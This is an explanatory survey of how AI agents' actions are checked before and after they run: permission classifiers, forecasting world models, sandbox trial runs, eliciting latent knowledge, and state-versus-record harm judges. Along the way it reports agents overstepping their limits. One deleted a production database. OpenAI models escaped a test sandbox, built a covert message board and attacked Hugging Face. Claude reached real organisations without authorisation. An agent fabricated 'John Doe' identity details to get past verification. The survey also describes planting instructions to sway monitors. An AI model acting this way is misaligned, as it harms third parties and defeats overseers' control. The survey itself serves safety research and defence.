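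Anthropic made these changes partly in response to Apollo Research, an AI safety company that inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

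Cursor, the company behind the agent that deleted PocketOS's database, goes further with a gate that can open files in the project before it decides. Two of its employees, Gomes and McPeak, describe the gate in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. Their example is `python script.py`, whose safety depends entirely on what is in the script. They tested the gate on 6,122 labelled cases from the company's own work and on artificial dangerous ones, but they give no miss rate, so readers can't tell how much harm the extra reading prevents.

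The argument against showing the gate more is that attackers can plant instructions in the web pages, emails and files that an agent reads. If the gate reads the same text as the agent, an attacker can try to persuade both, perhaps with a note that an administrator has already approved the deletion. Auto mode's classifier therefore receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. A separate program scans the tools' results for planted instructions before the agent reads them.

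Anthropic also withholds the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one might lead the classifier to a bad decision. The classifier did worse on the unauthorised actions when Anthropic included both the explanations and the tool results. But without the tool results, the classifier can't always check what an agent's action is based on. For example, if an agent cancels job abc123 and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the name in a query or invented it.

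A list of unsaved changes is a reasonable compromise because it is short and comes from a trusted program. An attacker has much less room to plant an argument there than in a web page. A gate that opens files itself, like Cursor's, loses some of this protection.

Tests of auto mode against planted instructions give limited evidence of how much its permission checks help, because the agents resisted nearly all of the attacks without them. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. With the permission checks switched off, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models.

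Giving a gate more facts about the system also doesn't help if it lacks the rule for judging them. Yang and colleagues gave nine models the tools' output as well as the request and the agent's calls. The miss rate rose slightly, from 58% to 62%. When the request stated the user's limits, adding the output reduced the miss rate from 9% to 2%. The fact that a file belongs to somebody else is useful only if the gate also has the rule that the user's permission doesn't extend to other people's files.

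### What a block does to the task

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how review before execution affects whether agents finish their tasks, using simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. The agents had to follow rules such as checking a customer's identity before changing an order. A verifier reviewed each proposed action. If it rejected one, it gave a reason, and the agent could try again.

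By the researchers' count, the verifier intercepted up to 94% of the proposals that broke a rule. Yet the agents never completed more than 5.3% of tasks without breaking a rule, and overall success barely changed. With the larger of the two models, the agent completed 22.7% of airline tasks without a verifier and 23.3% with one that knew the rules, and every one of those successes involved a violation. The "tax" in the title is the extra conversation and computing. Agents with a verifier also had an added planning step, and they used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

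This is weak evidence that blocking ruins tasks. Both models were small, with 9 and 20 billion parameters, and they often failed even when nothing was blocked. They succeeded in 21.3% of runs with no block or technical error, and in 18.7% of runs with a block but no technical error. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, rates the finding's certainty as very low because nobody has replicated it.

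Other results are more encouraging. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) had a gate explain its objection to the agent instead of ending the task. Harmful tool calls fell by 65% on average, and agents under attack from planted instructions completed about 10% more of their legitimate work, because the explanation could steer them back to the user's request. On one set of tasks with planted instructions, *StepGuard* cut the attackers' success rate from 25.1% to 1.2% without reducing legitimate work. On a more varied set, it cut the attackers' success rate from 21.2% to 9.3%, but the share of legitimate tasks completed also fell, from 73.3% to 66.7%.

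In everyday use, blocks seem to interrupt people fairly rarely. Gomes and McPeak report that Cursor's gate blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of conversations are interrupted at least once. Agents often find another way to continue after a block, but these figures don't measure whether the other way was safe.

*The Verifier Tax* shows how an agent can pass review and still break the rules. In one run without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The system accepted these details, and the agent got into an account without establishing who the customer was. Invented details like these were by far the most common violation in the shop tasks, and the verifier evidently let many of them through. Sah and colleagues propose a simple program that would reject any identifier that hadn't already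 appeared in the session. The program would have to read the tools' results, but it would only compare strings of characters, so it wouldn't follow instructions in hostile text.

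## Can the effects be forecast or simulated first?

The test by Wu and colleagues showed that a reviewer may be able to judge a command from a trial run even when it can't judge it from the text. Several methods give some view of the next state before the real action runs. A *world model* predicts the state an action will lead to. A statistical model can estimate the chance that an agent will ever reach a harmful state. A *sandbox*, an isolated copy of the system, lets someone run the action without affecting the real system.

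### One action, forecast in three ways

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to get a Python project running. The agent proposes to upgrade the operating system's own copy of Python. The project would then run, but the upgrade would break the package manager (the program that installs and updates other software) and some important services, because they depend on the old version. The repair could require reinstalling the whole system. The agent could avoid this by creating a virtual environment, a separate Python installation for the project alone.

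SafePred uses a language model as its world model. The model receives the screen contents, the proposed action, the task, the agent's plan, the last few steps and a list of safety rules. It predicts what the screen will show next, such as a new software version installed and the project running. It also predicts the action's long-term effect on the whole task, including whether it creates an obstacle that nobody can reverse. It then lists the rules these outcomes would break, and a fixed formula turns the list into a risk score. If the score is too high, the agent gets an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action.

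The world model predicts long-term effects without simulating the steps in between, because Chen, Liao and colleagues consider long simulations unreliable. Its prediction is therefore more like an expert's opinion on upgrading system software than a simulation of this particular computer. If its input doesn't show which services depend on the old version, the prediction can only be based on what is typical.

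ProbGuard, the monitor Wang, Poskitt and colleagues illustrated with an unattended stove, uses records of past runs instead. A designer chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent plans to change the system's Python and whether the package manager works. Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard counts how often past runs moved from one state to another and uses these counts to build a *Markov chain*, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present one.

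Suppose that when an agent plans the upgrade, 10% of the next steps lead to a broken package manager, 30% lead to a safe finish, and 60% leave the state unchanged. If x is the probability of ever reaching the broken state, then

x = 0.1 + 0.6x, which gives x = 0.25

The chance of staying safe is 75%. With a threshold of 90%, ProbGuard would intervene by halting the agent or adding a warning to its instructions. In the stove example, the chance was 86%, so the same threshold led to a warning.

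Hidden state can distort this estimate too. Suppose half the computers in the records had a service that depended on the old Python, but the designer's list of facts left this out. The true risk might be 50% on those computers and zero on the others, but ProbGuard would estimate 25% for both.

With a sandbox, someone can run the upgrade in a copy of the computer and test the package manager and the services there. Nobody has to know about the dependency in advance, as long as one of the tests uses it. Where the environment allows it, the controller in *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs two possible continuations in restored copies, estimates which one serves the user's task better, and carries out only that one for real. Here it could compare the upgrade with the virtual environment.

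A trial run shows what an action would do, but not whether anyone permitted it. In an example from Yan and colleagues, a user asks an agent to pay an invoice into account B, but the invoice contains a line telling it to pay account C instead. Both payments would go through in a trial run. PROVISO therefore also tracks where each part of the action came from. The amount may come from the invoice, but the recipient has to come from the user.

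### What the developers report

Chen, Liao and colleagues tested SafePred with GPT-4o as the agent. On OS-Harm, a set of desktop computer tasks, the share of tasks in which the agent obeyed the safety rules rose from 87.0% to 99.0%. On WASP, where attackers plant instructions in web pages, it rose from 54.8% to 97.6%. The agent also completed more tasks on both benchmarks. Its completion rate on WASP was 97.6%, 21.4 percentage points higher than with HarmonyGuard, a gate that judges actions by the current state alone.

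These totals are weaker evidence of foresight than they seem, because all the attacks in WASP count as short-term risks. Only OS-Harm included long-term risks, and the percentages imply 44 such tasks. The agent obeyed the rules in 41 of them without a guardrail and in all 44 with SafePred. It also obeyed them in all 44 with a generic safety warning, but then completed only one task. The paper reports that the agent completed 35.0% of the long-term tasks with SafePred, but its overall and short-term figures imply 11 of 44, or 25%, compared with 10 of 44 without a guardrail. Most of the improvement therefore came from short-term risks.

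In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a much faster forecaster that predicts in numbers instead of words. A small neural network keeps a compact summary of the run so far and predicts how the proposed action will change it. From this it computes one score for immediate danger and another for danger that is building up. Danger can build up when, for example, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared folder and later creates a public link to the folder, which exposes the file even though each step looks routine.

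DreamGuard averages 25 milliseconds per check. On SafetyDrift, a benchmark of such gradual risks, it intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of the dangerous runs and wrongly interrupted 3.7% of the safe ones. However, Lin, Yu and colleagues had trained it on other runs from the same benchmark. On three benchmarks not used in training, it wrongly interrupted between 9.8% and 29.4% of safe runs. In a live test with GPT-5.1 as the agent, it scored 72.92% for safety and 90.38% for useful work, the best combination among the guardrails compared.

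The same researchers tested SafePred, which detected only 15% to 38% of the dangerous runs and took 7 to 19 seconds per check. Its developers designed it for agents that work through a screen, so these tests may have suited it poorly. Even so, the gap between these results and the developers' own is a reason to be cautious about both sets of claims.

ProbGuard's results show how much safety and task completion depend on the response to a forecast. In simulated household tasks, unsafe behaviour fell from 40.63% of runs to 14.07% when the agent received warnings, while completed tasks fell from 59.38% to 47.74%. When ProbGuard halted the agent instead, unsafe behaviour fell to 2.60%, but the agent completed only 10.42% of its tasks.

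In a driving simulator, ProbGuard warned of all seven violations before they occurred. The warnings came up to 38.66 seconds ahead at a setting that also raised an alarm in every safe drive, and between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead at a setting with no false alarms. Each of its models used only 30 recorded runs. A formal guarantee of accuracy would need between 185 and about 100,000 runs, depending on the task and the kind of guarantee, and still wouldn't cover errors caused by facts missing from the designer's list.

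PROVISO used trial runs in only one of its four main tests. In that test, attackers planted instructions in the results of an agent's tools. They achieved their goal in 0.28% of attacked runs, and the agent completed 85.41% of its tasks under attack. With SecAlign, the rival defence with the highest task completion under attack, the figures were 3.46% and 83.35%. The main tests of PROVISO's components covered how it selects and reads information, so they don't measure how much the trial runs contributed.

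### An independent test of forecasts

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared three arrangements:

- The agent works without any outside forecast.
- The agent can ask a world model about an action, but it can ignore the answer.
- A gate asks the world model about the agent's proposed actions and blocks those with too high a risk. The agent then gets feedback and proposes something else.

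The world model followed SafePred's approach, and by default the same language model served as both agent and world model. The researchers tested four agents in two environments. One had digital office tasks, such as filing a compliance report, with rules about which tools and records the agent could use and where information could go. The other had simulated household tasks, such as cleaning an electric fan. The digital safety score below runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the agent breaks these rules. The household figure is the percentage of runs in which the agent finished the task safely, according to the benchmark.

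| Agent | Digital safety, no forecast | Digital safety, optional forecast | Digital safety, forecast gate | Household safe completion, no forecast | Household safe completion, optional forecast | Household safe completion, forecast gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4% | 20.0% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3% | 28.9% | 21.2% |
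| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5% | 22.0% | 26.0% |

On the digital tasks, the gate raised all four agents' safety scores by 2.7 to 10.1 points. The score for completed work fell by 8.4 points for GLM and 4.7 for GPT, and changed little for the other two. Replacing Qwen's world model with Gemini or DeepSeek gave the same pattern, with smaller gains in safety.

In the household results, the gate helped Gemini considerably, hurt GLM and made little difference to the others. GPT's figure fell by 5.5 points when forecasts were optional, even though it never requested one. The content of the forecasts can't have caused that drop, so changes of a few points in the household figures mean little.

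The gate also raised average token use per task from about 135,000 to 850,000 on the digital tasks (6.3 times as many) and from 45,000 to 141,000 on the household tasks (3.2 times).

The experiment did not include a gate that judges actions without a forecast. The digital results therefore show that a gate with forecasts is safer than no gate, but not that it is safer than a gate without them. SafePred's comparison with HarmonyGuard addresses that question more directly, though it comes from SafePred's developers.

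Optional forecasts did little good. On the digital tasks, agents asked for one in 25% to 47% of runs. They changed their next proposal after about 90% of these forecasts, but turned an unsafe action into a safe one in at most 20% of cases. Sometimes a forecast just reassured the agent. In one run, an agent asked about filing a compliance report it had prepared. The forecast gave a risk of zero, the agent filed the report, and the benchmark recorded a violation of an access rule.

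Zhao and colleagues also tested seven world models on recorded runs. Each model predicted whether the proposed action, or a specific one of the next few actions, would be risky. Many were accurate overall but missed a lot of the risky actions. This can happen because most actions are harmless. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a model that never warns about anything is 95% accurate. *Recall*, the share of risky actions that a model identifies, generally fell for actions further ahead, though not steadily. It fell less for Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments.

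This test is harder than the task a gate has to perform. To judge the fifth action ahead, the world model has to predict both what the agent will do and how the environment will respond. Predicting the right danger one step too early counts as wrong, whereas a gate only has to predict whether harm is likely to follow at some point. Still, the low recall is a problem for forecasting guardrails, because their main advantage over ordinary gates should be in detecting delayed harm.

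### Altered forecasts and real trial runs

The researchers then altered the forecasts to find out which part was responsible for the gain in safety. These are the results for Qwen on the digital tasks:

| Feedback the agent received | Basis for blocking | Safety score | Completion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No forecast gate | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | World model's risk judgment | 85.1 | 82.4 |
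| Unrelated text | World model's risk judgment | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted forecast | Opposite of that judgment | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Results of a trial run | Judgment based on the trial run | 84.7 | 78.3 |

When unrelated text replaced the explanation, the agent might read only that the workspace contained several folders. The gate still had the world model's original judgment and could block actions rated as risky. This shows that Qwen's safety gain didn't depend on the explanation, although the explanation did help Qwen find another way to finish the task. Zhao and colleagues conclude that safety gains can survive corrupted predictions, but this test corrupted only the explanation, not the judgment used for blocking. GLM showed the same pattern. Gemini became less safe and completed less with unrelated text, so it seems to have relied more on the explanations.

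Inverting the forecast made the gate block actions the world model predicted would be safe and allow those it predicted would be dangerous. Most proposed actions are harmless, so this stopped nearly all the work and left the agent few chances to break rules. Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety in this condition but only 4.7 for completion. A high safety score is therefore evidence of good forecasts only if the agent also gets its work done.

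For the trial runs, the researchers restored the current state in a sandbox, ran the proposed action there and checked the result against the available safety rules. Qwen's safety score was about the same with trial runs (84.7) as with forecasts (85.1). Real evidence should have prevented violations caused by mistaken forecasts, so most of the remaining ones must have come from something the checks didn't cover, or from later steps. Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 with forecasts to 82.4 with trial runs, and its completion score rose slightly. For GLM, trial runs and forecasts gave similar results.

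A gate can also fail because the agent retries a blocked action. In one household run, the gate stopped an agent from pouring water beside a live power strip, and the feedback recommended switching the strip off. The simulation didn't allow that, so the agent proposed pouring again. This time the world model estimated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, so the gate let the agent pour, and the run failed its safety check.

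If a gate wrongly allows 5% of dangerous proposals, and its mistakes are independent, an agent that makes ten such proposals has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of getting at least one through, even if it isn't trying to deceive the gate. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in planning, where a search for the best action tends to favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically.

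### What a copy leaves out

A sandbox can reproduce a system's state and the agent's action, but not what other people and programs will do, unless someone builds that in. An email sent in a sandbox reaches nobody, so the test can't show whether someone would misunderstand it, forward it or act on it. Similarly, if two doctors are on call and at least one must stay, separate trial runs would approve both doctors' requests for the night off, because each copy would still have the other doctor on call.

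Outside services raise a similar difficulty. A payment sent to the real payment company is a real payment, so a trial needs a stand-in, and its result depends on what the stand-in's programmer expected the real service to do. PocketOS could have copied its own software but not Railway's. A stand-in for Railway would have revealed the loss of the backups only if its programmer had known that wiping a volume deletes them, and anyone who knew that could have objected to the deletion without a trial.

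Some effects also take too long to appear. An upgrade might break only a report that runs at the end of the month, and a ten-minute trial would miss the failure unless someone moved the copy's clock forward. The trial's result can go out of date before the agent acts. Engineers can reduce this problem by building a *digital twin*, a model that they keep synchronised with one particular real system, but the twin still lacks information about how outsiders will behave and about future events.

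Trial runs work best when the copy contains everything that matters. For example, a trial deletion of project files works well if the copy contains the whole project. Even then, trial runs have practical limits. Yan and colleagues note that PROVISO needs an environment it can restore and extra resources to run both alternatives.

### Trusting the most cautious plausible theory

When nobody can copy the whole system, a gate has to rely on a theory of how it works, and the theory may be wrong. Suppose two theories fit what an agent has seen of a cloud provider. Under theory A, the provider stores backups separately, and deleting a certain volume has a 1% chance of causing serious harm. Under theory B, the backups are in the volume, and the chance is 90%. The evidence so far makes A 95% likely and B 5% likely. The average chance of harm is

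0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 5.45%

A gate with a 10% limit would allow the deletion because the average risk is within that limit, even though the real risk is either 1% or 90%, depending on which theory is true.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose relying on a theory that is cautious but still plausible. They multiply each theory's probability given the evidence by the chance of harm it predicts. The prediction of the theory with the highest product then serves as an upper limit on the true risk. In this example, the products are 0.0095 for A and 0.045 for B, so the gate uses B's predicted 90% chance of harm and blocks the deletion.

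The proof that this works is short. Call the chosen theory c and the true one t. The chosen theory has the highest product, so

w(c) × h(c) ≥ w(t) × h(t)

As evidence accumulates, the true theory eventually becomes the most probable one, so w(t) is at least as large as w(c). The inequality then requires h(c) to be at least as large as h(t), so from that point on the gate never underestimates the risk.

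Before that point, the gate can pick A even when B is true. Suppose B is true but the evidence so far makes it only 1% likely. The products are then 0.0099 for A and 0.009 for B, so the gate picks A and sets the limit at 1%. The theorem guarantees that such mistakes eventually stop, but it doesn't specify how much evidence that takes.

The result also assumes that the true theory is among those the system considers and has a starting probability above zero. The observations must be independent samples from one unchanging process, which is unrealistic for an agent whose actions change what it sees next. Bengio and colleagues prove another bound for data that don't meet this condition. Both bounds hold only with some probability, and raising that probability generally loosens them. Someone must also supply information about what counts as harm, and computing the probabilities for a realistic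 set of theories may take an enormous amount of work.

Even if all this were possible, the gate might block much useful work while alarming theories remained plausible. More evidence, such as the page on backups in Railway's manual, would help. Bengio and colleagues also point out that an agent might find situations in which harm occurs but the system doesn't record it, in which case the bound would cover only recorded harm.

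### Correct forecasts that omit the harm

Even a perfect prediction of what people will observe can leave out the harm. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that controls the doors, sensors and other equipment in a building that protects a diamond. A world model predicts what the security camera will show under each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose predicted video looks best.

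Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might lead to a thief taking the diamond and placing a picture of it in front of the camera. The forecast would correctly show a diamond on camera, and people would approve the plan. To predict the video correctly, the world model would probably need some internal representation of the tampering. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of getting the model to report such facts *eliciting latent knowledge*.

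An obvious solution is to train a second component, a reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can supply the correct answers for simple cases that they fully understand. But two very different reporters would pass this training:

- A *direct translator* converts what the world model represents into terms people understand. If the world model represents a theft, the reporter answers that the diamond is gone.
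- A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video. If the theft is invisible on camera, it answers that the diamond is safe.

Both give the same answers whenever people can see what happened, so the training examples can't distinguish them. They differ only when people need help. If some of the people's answers were wrong, training would even favour the human simulator, because the simulator would reproduce those mistakes.

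Adding more cameras makes tampering harder, but a sufficiently capable system might find a plan that deceives all of them. The Alignment Research Center later suggested another approach in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Researchers would first use cases without tampering to find the normal explanation for why the predicted video shows a diamond. They would then check whether the same explanation accounts for each new prediction. A picture of the diamond placed in front of the camera would produce the same image, but the normal explanation would not account for it.

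These arguments concern the worst case. The Alignment Research Center wrote in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that it could describe a failure for every training strategy it had thought of, but that such situations might or might not arise in practice. Today's agents often have a simpler problem. A world model could correctly predict that volumeDelete will return a success message, yet have no information about the backups. Better questions can't elicit a fact that the model doesn't have, so this problem requires another look at the system, whereas an unreported fact requires a way to get it out of the model.

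### Proving safety within a model of the world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue that powerful AI systems should come with guarantees like those regulators demand for aircraft and nuclear power plants. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of harm, that anyone can check.

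Dalrymple and colleagues argue mainly that testing can't provide enough assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results can also stop being valid when the world changes. A self-driving car might complete a million test miles safely, but other drivers may behave more aggressively once they get used to such cars. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI today to early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better engineering knowledge later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

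The obvious objection is that the proof applies only to the world model. Suppose a verifier uses a world model in which backups are stored separately from the volume, and proves that an agent will never destroy the last copy of a database. The proof could be flawless, and the agent could still destroy every copy at a provider that keeps backups on the same volume as the data. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every possible future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of assuming more effects than will occur. Critics can reply that nobody knows how to build such a model for an agent that deals with people, and that a sufficiently pessimistic one would rule out almost every action.

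Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They allow for a range of world models, and for probabilistic limits where a full proof isn't possible. They accept that terms such as "harm" are hard to define formally, and suggest using several specifications or definitions that apply only in a particular setting. Bengio and colleagues call it an open question whether the programme can succeed, even though Bengio co-wrote the original proposal.

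The approach seems most promising for narrow systems whose behaviour is fully documented. A database company could specify exactly what each request does, and a verifier could check that an agent's plan always leaves one intact backup. The general limits on judging arbitrary programs wouldn't prevent this if the plan used only a restricted set of requests. Verifying that an email won't mislead its reader seems much harder, because the world model would have to include that reader.

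## How reliably is harm noticed after the action has run?

Once an action has run, someone can inspect the resulting state instead of having to predict it. There is also a *record* of the agent's tool calls, their results and the agent's messages. The record and the state can support different verdicts on the same run. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, give the example of an agent that emails a slide deck to a group, as its user asked. The record looks routine, but the group's member list includes an address outside the company.

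In a run described in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed a healthcare programming project, uploaded the code and got full marks. A scan of the 11 uploaded files then found a fake secret key that had been planted for the test. The record contained a clue, since the agent had displayed the project's credentials at step 36 and dismissed them as "not relevant".

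### Judging the record and the state

Setia and colleagues measured how much harm each kind of evidence reveals. One judge, a language model, read only the record. A second used the same model and definition of harm, but saw only the state, which it could explore with read-only tools. A third had both. The table shows the share of confirmed harms that each arrangement caught:

| Environment | Confirmed harms | Record judge | State judge | Either of those two | One judge with both |
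|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files and shell commands | 44 | 68% | 89% | 93% | 91% |
| Web browser | 22 | 23% | 95% | 95% | 91% |
| OS-Harm (desktop tasks) | 61 | 67% | 64% | 77% | 69% |

In the first two environments together, the two separate judges caught 94% of the harms between them, compared with 53% for the record judge alone. The state judge alone caught 91%, so the record judge added little. On OS-Harm the judges complemented each other more, with six harms that only the state judge caught and eight that only the record judge caught.

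The record judge often missed harm when an agent took an unusual route. In one browser task, the agent replaced the user's payment card with a decoy, which looked like an ordinary edit in the record. The state judge mostly missed cases where the agent had obeyed an improper instruction but left the system unchanged. It also missed a deletion because, without a snapshot from before the run, it couldn't distinguish a deleted file from one that had never existed.

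The judge given both kinds of evidence investigated less than the state judge. On OS-Harm it made an average of 7.4 calls to gather evidence, compared with 18.5 for the state judge, apparently because it already had an account of what had happened. The paper also reports that the judge with both kinds of evidence missed more harms than the state judge, but the paper's counts show this only in the browser, where the difference was one case.

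The wording of the record can also mislead a judge. In a small test, the agent's commands and the resulting state stayed the same, but the presentation of the task changed. When the task asked for a statement of compliance, the record judge caught four of six harms. When the task also began by describing the work as authorised, the record judge caught one. The state judge caught all six both times. Six runs are too few to establish the size of the effect, but an attacker could easily exploit it.

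### What the percentages leave out

These figures measure recall against confirmed harms, so they depend on the method of confirmation. In the first two environments, a separate check with full access inspected the system after each run. This favours the state judge, and the check couldn't confirm harm that left no mark on the system. On OS-Harm, people labelled the runs from the records, which favours the record judge. Some of the state judge's apparent false alarms there may have been real harms that the labellers couldn't see.

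Recall also doesn't count false alarms. The record judge raised false alarms on 6 of 86 harmless OS-Harm runs, and at least one of the two judges did so on 15. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs are harmful and the same recall and false-alarm rates hold. The record judge would catch 67 harmful runs and flag about 690 harmless ones. Flagging a run when either judge raises an alarm would catch 77 harmful runs but also flag about 1,730 harmless ones, so about one alarm in 23 would be real.

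Harms that nobody confirms don't appear in these figures at all. Ecologists face a similar problem when they count animals, and they estimate the total from the overlap between two separate catches. Across all three environments, the state judge caught 99 harms, the record judge 76, and both caught the same 66. If their mistakes were independent, the total would be about

99 × 76 / 66 = 114

At least one of the two judges caught 109 of the 127 harms, so both missed 18. The judges' verdicts alone suggest that both missed about five. This estimate is too low because some harms are hard for both judges to see, so a company that had only the verdicts would have been too confident in them.

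### Reading a model's internal activity

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers before it produces an answer. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, tested whether these numbers contain evidence of harm that the answer omits. They used pairs of records with identical messages and the same final tool call, but in one record the tool's definition lacked some information, which made the call unsafe. Three guard models did no better than chance at scoring the unsafe record as more dangerous. A simple calculation on the guard models' internal numbers ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly.

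Jiao and Anderson then built a detector, TACIT, that uses the numbers a model computes internally as it processes an agent's record. This model need not be the one that acted. On six benchmarks, TACIT scored 86.2 out of 100, compared with 62.3 for the best open guard model. The scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on safe and unsafe records. But when Jiao and Anderson left each benchmark out of training before testing on it, TACIT's lead shrank, with scores of 65.7 against 61.1. On TraceSafe, the benchmark that supplied the pairs, its score fell from 86.5 to 48.3. Most of TACIT's advantage therefore depends on training on similar cases.

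TACIT is fast because it doesn't have to write an answer. This makes it more practical for live monitoring than the state judge, which took about two and a half minutes per OS-Harm run with one of its models. But TACIT works only from the record, so it couldn't detect the outside address in the email group unless the agent had displayed the list of members.

### How much harm happens before someone stops it

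If an agent does damage at a roughly steady rate,

harm before it stops ≈ rate of damage × (time to notice + time to stop)

*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where harm was noticed quickly. In a smart-home test, an assistant read a device schedule with a corrupted entry, and an alert came 15 seconds after the assistant began answering requests. By then, in a typical run, it had sent seven lamp commands based on the bad schedule, or about 0.47 a second. 99% of stop signals arrived within 2.3 seconds, which at that rate would be enough time for the assistant to send about one more bad command.

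The next bad command wasn't due until 7.6 seconds after the alert, so a prompt signal could prevent all 13 remaining bad commands. The formula gives an average, but whether a signal arrives in time depends on when the next action is due. When one action does all the damage, as in PocketOS's nine-second deletion, noticing it afterwards can only help with recovery.

In slower cases, the time between inspections can matter more than the speed of the response. Suppose an agent copies 20 customer records a day into a folder that outsiders can read. Staff inspect the folder every 30 days and need two days to close it after finding the leak. If the leak starts at a random time, the next inspection is 15 days away on average, so an average of 20 × (15 + 2) = 340 records are exposed. Weekly inspections would reduce that average to 20 × (3.5 + 2) = 110, while closing the folder a day sooner would prevent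 only 20 exposures.

Noticing a problem also doesn't ensure that anyone stops it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an OpenAI team had seen models reaching the internet from their sandbox in late May. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but the evaluation continued. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company missed some warning signs and did not act on others.

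The June alert concerned a message board that the agents had improvised from shared software storage. Zhan and colleagues report that OpenAI eventually halted the experiments and wiped the storage, but newly started agents built another board within two days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 joined the attack. The rate of damage therefore varied greatly, and deleting the first board did not fix whatever had led the agents to build it.

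OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the guardrails it uses in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. That is encouraging, but detection achieves little without a response, as the June alert showed. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI now plans to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and to pause the work automatically if they don't resolve it. Thirty minutes is short compared with the weeks in this case, but at the lamp assistant's rate it would still allow about 840 bad commands.

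A response can also hit the wrong target. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a team of AI agents handling a simulated security incident. One agent correctly identified the compromised machine and pointed out that the lead agent had isolated a different one, but the lead refused to change the target.

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends automated monitoring that halts an agent or calls in a person while the agent is still working. It advises developers to monitor most closely when the stakes are high, when the action is irreversible, and when the agent has wide freedom, such as a lasting memory or a free choice of tools. Live monitoring alone can't prevent the harm from a single irreversible payment, so the paper also recommends checks before actions run. It warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running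 the agents, and that badly calibrated monitors can raise more alarms than people can handle. The paper draws on experience in other safety-critical industries and doesn't estimate how much harm such monitoring would prevent.

### Harm outside the inspected system

Checking a database after a leak may not reveal the harm, because copying a secret doesn't change the original. Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI, 2026) argues that evaluators should examine what information an agent retrieved and who received it, because a task's final output can look successful even when data has leaked.

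Checking afterwards works only if someone reads the right records. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. Anthropic managed to reach two of these organisations, and neither had noticed, according to The State of AI. The review missed a set of runs with internet access, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. Those runs contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic had not noticed for about seven months even though it had the full transcript.

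One organisation may also hold the records of an action while another suffers the damage. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned it was responsible for the Hugging Face attack only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found they had already been revoked.

### Which action caused the harm?

A simple way to test whether an action caused a harm is to ask whether the harm would have happened without it. This works for PocketOS, where the data would have survived without the deletion request. It is less helpful for the two doctors' agents and the empty rota. Somebody would have been on call if only one of the removals had happened, so both count as causes. If two agents independently publish the same password, neither action counts as a cause, because the other would have leaked the password anyway.

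A final state can also contain damage from before the agent started. In one of Setia and colleagues' cases, the separate check confirmed that someone had tampered with a machine's list of network addresses, but its evidence suggested that the tampering predated the run. The record judge had called this harm and the state judge hadn't, so it is likely that the state judge was right and the official label was wrong.

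Even when the harmful action is known, it may be unclear who took it. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), which analyses five incidents involving coding agents or developers' credentials, points out that online services often can't tell an agent's actions from its user's, because both use the same credentials and nothing ties an action to the person who authorised it.

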